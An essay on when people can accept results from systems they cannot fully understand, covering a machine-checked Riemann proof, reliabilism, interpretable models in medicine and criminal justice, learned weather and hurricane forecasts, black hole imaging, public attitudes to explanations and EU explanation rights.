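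Others value certainty for its own sake. Hales says that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. A certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis has immediate uses, because mathematicians have proved many theorems on the assumption that the hypothesis or its generalisation is true. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that always works if a generalised version holds. With a later bound by Eric Bach, the test needs at most about 4,200 trial values for a 20-digit number. Anyone who uses it can now drop the assumption without reading a line of Alpöge's code. (A slower test that needs no assumption has existed since 2002.)

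Most number theorists, however, already believed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so the answer was never what interested them most. In March 2026, Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports a similar view from Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, who compared a correct and understood proof to a Rosetta Stone because it would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. A certificate cannot provide that dictionary, even if the code contains everything needed to write it.

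A third view, between these two, is that the work of understanding comes after the answer. Tao thinks the proof will take time to digest, and James Maynard told Nature that it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it. Persiflage tells students that understanding is the goal, but welcomes the proof and looks forward to learning about it as mathematicians work it out together. The Lean and Mathlib communities end their certificate by looking forward to explanations of the proof's new ideas.

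This is the most sensible response to a proof that already exists, but the four-colour theorem shows that understanding doesn't always follow. Two decades of work on that proof shortened the list of cases but didn't better explain why four colours are enough. The Riemann proof offers more hope because it seems to rest on a chain of recognisable ideas, whereas much of the four-colour proof is a search through cases. Even so, nobody could say in the Riemann proof's first weeks whether those ideas would be useful elsewhere.

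How mathematicians organise the work also matters. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support translating mathematics into Lean on a large scale but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its million-dollar prize for each Millennium problem only after a solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, undergone at least two years of scrutiny and gained general acceptance among mathematicians. A Lean certificate alone would not meet those conditions, so anyone who wants the prize has a reason to explain the proof.

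## How black-box outputs are accepted in practice

Mathematicians can accept the Riemann proof before they understand it because small, well-tested programs have checked every step. No program can check a diagnosis or a weather forecast that way. People who rely on learning systems in medicine and weather forecasting need other evidence that the results will be right, and they disagree about whether this evidence can replace understanding how the system works.

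### The case for relying on a reliable process

Reliabilists accept a result if the process that produced it is usually right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compared such a process to an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but the owner of a reliable machine can expect the next cup to be good too.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek apply this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019) and call it computational reliabilism. A simulation may take far more steps than anyone could follow. Goldman's version does not require people to show that a process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want scientists to give reasons, and they name four sources:

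- Verification and validation: the program solves its equations correctly, and its results match measurements.
- Robustness: different models of the same thing agree. For example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one infected 5% to 10% more of the population.
- Track record: similar techniques have a history of successes and failures.
- Expert judgement: specialists find the assumptions and results plausible.

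Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger than expert judgement, which is rather weak by itself. Each source must itself be reliable, and they admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. The strongest source, verification and validation, is also only partly available for a learned solution. Scientists can validate its results but have little to verify them against, because nobody wrote down the equations it is supposed to solve.

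In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and warns against equating reliability with accuracy. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on over 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. Given one photograph of each, it could pick out the criminal about 95% of the time. When they shuffled the labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still argues that no one would be justified in believing its classifications, because facial features alone are no reason to think someone is a criminal.

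Critics of the study pointed out that the two sets of photographs came from different sources and that the non-criminals seemed to be smiling slightly. If the network relied on the smiles, it would misclassify criminals who smiled. Durán's example supports his claim that reliability requires more than a high score, but it also shows how hard it can be to judge reliability without asking what the network relies on.

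### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors have long relied on treatments they did not understand. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

London also argues that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would prevent the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this belief was false. He therefore thinks careful testing matters more than explanation where doctors know little about causes, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". He would restrict each system to tasks on which researchers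 have tested it, compare it with existing care and keep auditing it.

Whether a network's output is safe to use can depend on the decision it is used for. One network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have put asthma patients in danger. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about deaths under existing practice, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision.

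He is right about that, but somebody had to notice the problem first. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the prediction. The researchers discovered the danger because they had also trained a readable set of rules on the same data, and one of the rules was that asthma lowers the risk.

Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, while a network's results may depend on local habits, as Deep Patient's seemed to depend on which tests doctors ordered. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that models often do extremely well in training but fail in use because conditions have changed or the model relied on a misleading cue.

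Developers can update a model when conditions change, but its users may then not know how its behaviour has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this problem update opacity. It also argues that reliabilism cannot yet settle what a doctor should do when she disagrees with the system. Presumably she should defer to whichever is more reliable, but often nobody knows which that is.

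Hatherley defends interpretable systems in medicine, arguing that patients benefit from an accurate prediction only if doctors use it and interpret it well. A preference for accurate black boxes could therefore be the "lethal prejudice", a phrase London used for the preference for interpretable systems. Comparing how patients fare when doctors use each kind of system would test this better than comparing the systems' accuracy alone.

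### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that people usually have to choose between accuracy and understanding. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes after the fact, because those explanations may misrepresent how the model works.

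One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The company keeps the formula secret. Rudin and her colleagues found a short set of rules that predicts arrests within two years about as accurately. The rules predict an arrest for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

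and for nobody else. A defendant can check whether the court has his age and record right, and a critic can object that the rules treat men and women differently.

According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin also proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. This would rule out nearly all black boxes in such decisions, since failing to find such a model doesn't prove that none exists.

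Rudin's case is strongest when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as ages and offences. It is harder to write short rules for the pixels of a scan, although she has also worked on image networks that explain an answer by showing similar training pictures. She and London agree more than their slogans suggest. He objects to giving up accuracy for interpretability, which she thinks is seldom necessary. They disagree mainly about how often accuracy and interpretability conflict, and who should have to prove it.

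### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is an unusually good field for judging a method by its track record, because forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right. Traditional models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and water. Learned models use patterns from decades of past weather to predict what will follow current conditions.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its first learned model, the AIFS, into operation in February 2025. That July, it added an ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes (ECMWF, 2025). Both run alongside the centre's physics-based model. *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (ECMWF, 2026) reports that the AIFS had errors 5% to 15% lower than the physics-based model for most variables in the medium range. When the centre compared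 its learned and physics-based ensembles with weather-station measurements, the learned one was better for temperature near the ground but worse for wind speed.

Hurricane forecasters have also adopted learned models quickly. WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center tested them with partners before using them for operational decisions in 2025. Jacobs's *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (2025) gives a preliminary comparison over 13 storms. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's model missed a storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) cites a later DeepMind paper in which the model's three-day forecasts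 were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

In October 2026, conventional models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the center closely followed DeepMind's forecast. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. Yet two hurricane experts said in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that they did not know why the model was right, and one said this made forecasters a little uncomfortable.

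Wallace Hogsett of the Hurricane Center told Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, that performance over a whole season matters more than performance on one storm. The center also blends several models, learned and physics-based, and its specialists decide which ones best capture a given storm. Forecasters thus check the results against the weather, compare models with each other and apply their own judgement, which covers most of Durán and Formanek's list. However, the models are not fully independent, because physics-based models helped produce the data used to train the learned ones.

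A model can also score well while getting some of the physics wrong. An earlier version of the AIFS predicted vertical air movements that were too strong at the top of the atmosphere. The version that went live in May 2026 corrected this, but ECMWF found that the correction did not directly improve the forecast scores. The centre concluded that its developers also need to check whether the predicted atmosphere is physically consistent. They can do this from the output, without knowing how the network works.

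### Weather that nobody has seen before

A track record is least informative about conditions it does not include. The laws of physics still hold when the temperature passes a historical record, but a learned model has no examples from beyond that record. *Beyond the record* (2026) describes the first global test of this, by Zhang and colleagues. The learned models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew the further the weather exceeded the old record.

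Other researchers have since argued that the result depends heavily on how the models are scored. Suppose there is a 90% chance that tomorrow's high will be 36°C and a 10% chance of a record 44°C. A model trained to minimise average squared error will predict 36.8°C, even if it has correctly learned the chance of a record, so it will seem to miss nearly every record. Scoring models only on days when a record fell favours those that predict records often, since a model that predicted one every day would never miss.

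*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds this pattern in real forecasts. The physics-based model predicted records much more often than the learned models and usually did better on days when extremes occurred. The learned models generally did better when false alarms counted more than misses. After separating out such differences in calibration, the paper concludes that all the models contained similar amounts of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that learned models have greater potential accuracy than physics-based models for record-breaking events overall.

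Models that forecast a range of outcomes avoid much of the problem. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), these models missed far fewer heat records over land than the physics-based ensemble. This is good evidence that learned models can predict some things beyond their training data. But the researchers could test the models only on records that have already been broken, so forecasters will have to keep testing them as the climate moves further from the training data.

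### Images of black holes

Astronomers cannot check an image of a black hole against the black hole itself. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, but they collect only a small part of the information needed for a picture. Many images fit the data, so imaging programs fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that the image should be smooth. Data arrive faster than astronomers can analyse them, which makes fast learned methods attractive.

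Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can trust a learning system without understanding its inner workings if they meet several conditions. The training examples must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and astronomers must track any biases that their choices introduce. They must also test the system on problems that other methods have already solved. On new problems, they should trust only results that independent methods also reach.

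A network that estimated the density of matter in the universe from a single galaxy illustrates the need for varied examples. It was accurate to within about 10% on galaxies from the set of simulated universes it had learned from, but it failed on galaxies from another set. Testing it only on the first set would not have revealed this failure.

The conditions for accepting a black-box output are easy to meet when people can inspect the results. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in pictures from the Hubble telescope, and researchers trained a network on their work. The network found 2,487 more candidates, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them without needing to know how it had recognised the trails.

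PRIMO, a program that produced a sharper image of the black hole in the galaxy M87, is a harder case. It learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and used them to fill the gaps in the telescope's data. The extra sharpness exceeds the telescopes' resolution, so it depends on the simulations, and no independent method can confirm it. Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on it. PRIMO's developers also published a version blurred to the telescopes' resolution.

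PRIMO is not a deep neural network, and its algorithm is relatively easy to follow. Doboszewski and Elder are more worried about the simulations. No simulation of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy satisfied all 11 constraints that astronomers had drawn from observations. The astronomers could not tell whether the physics was incomplete, a measurement was wrong or the calculation was at fault. A more readable imaging program would not solve this problem, because astronomers lack an understanding of the subject matter.

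### Whether people want explanations

Doboszewski and Elder acknowledge that astronomy is an easier case than medicine or criminal justice because a biased image is unlikely to hurt anyone. People affected by a decision may want a reason for it as well as a good chance that it is correct.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, studied attitudes to explainable AI in seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was for AI to be explainable, even if it was accurate, in each of 20 uses. The median rating was 4 out of 5, with parole decisions near the top and organising photographs near the bottom. In a later study, participants considered explanations nearly as important for a system that was 90% accurate as for one that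 was 60% accurate.

The answers changed when participants had to trade accuracy for explanations. They moved a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was "not at all accurate". On average, they preferred accuracy, slightly more so when the stakes were high. But a system that is never accurate is useless even if people can explain it, so we can infer little from this about whether a patient would give up two percentage points of accuracy for a clear reason. Nussberger and colleagues also concede that they may have inflated the preference for accuracy by describing it in terms of mistakes.

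Members of citizens' juries in Britain cared less about explanations in healthcare than in other fields. Those who favoured explanations wanted people to be able to use them to improve their future prospects and to find bias in the systems. In Denmark, Ploug (2021) had people choose between medical AI systems that differed in several ways. Participants gave the most weight to whether a physician kept final responsibility, followed by whether the decision could be explained. People may therefore want someone to be responsible for a decision more than they want an explanation of how the system made it.

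### What European law asks for

A person refused a loan cannot be expected to evaluate the lender's statistics. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* assigns that task to developers and the authorities that use their systems. It distinguishes this evaluation from giving people what they need to contest a decision, and European law requires some of both.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her too great a risk. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the EU's data protection regulation entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. The court held that neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested telling her to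 what extent different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh its interests against hers.

This ruling requires some understanding of the model, but not of its weights. The customer must be able to learn what would have changed the outcome, which resembles the ability to intervene. The explanation must describe what the company actually did, so a plausible but false account of the model should not satisfy the court.

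Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask whoever used a high-risk system to explain the main elements of a decision based on it and the system's role in that decision. This applies when the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and lending. The explanation would mostly help people understand the output and what was done with it, and it is unclear how much the system's user must reveal about the model. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, which is closer to what a reliabilist would ask for.

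The right to an explanation in Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for some other systems. The right depends on which systems count as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before those duties apply.

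Neither law requires anyone to understand the subject matter. A bank could correctly tell a customer which facts about her lowered her score, even if nobody knew why people with similar records miss more payments.
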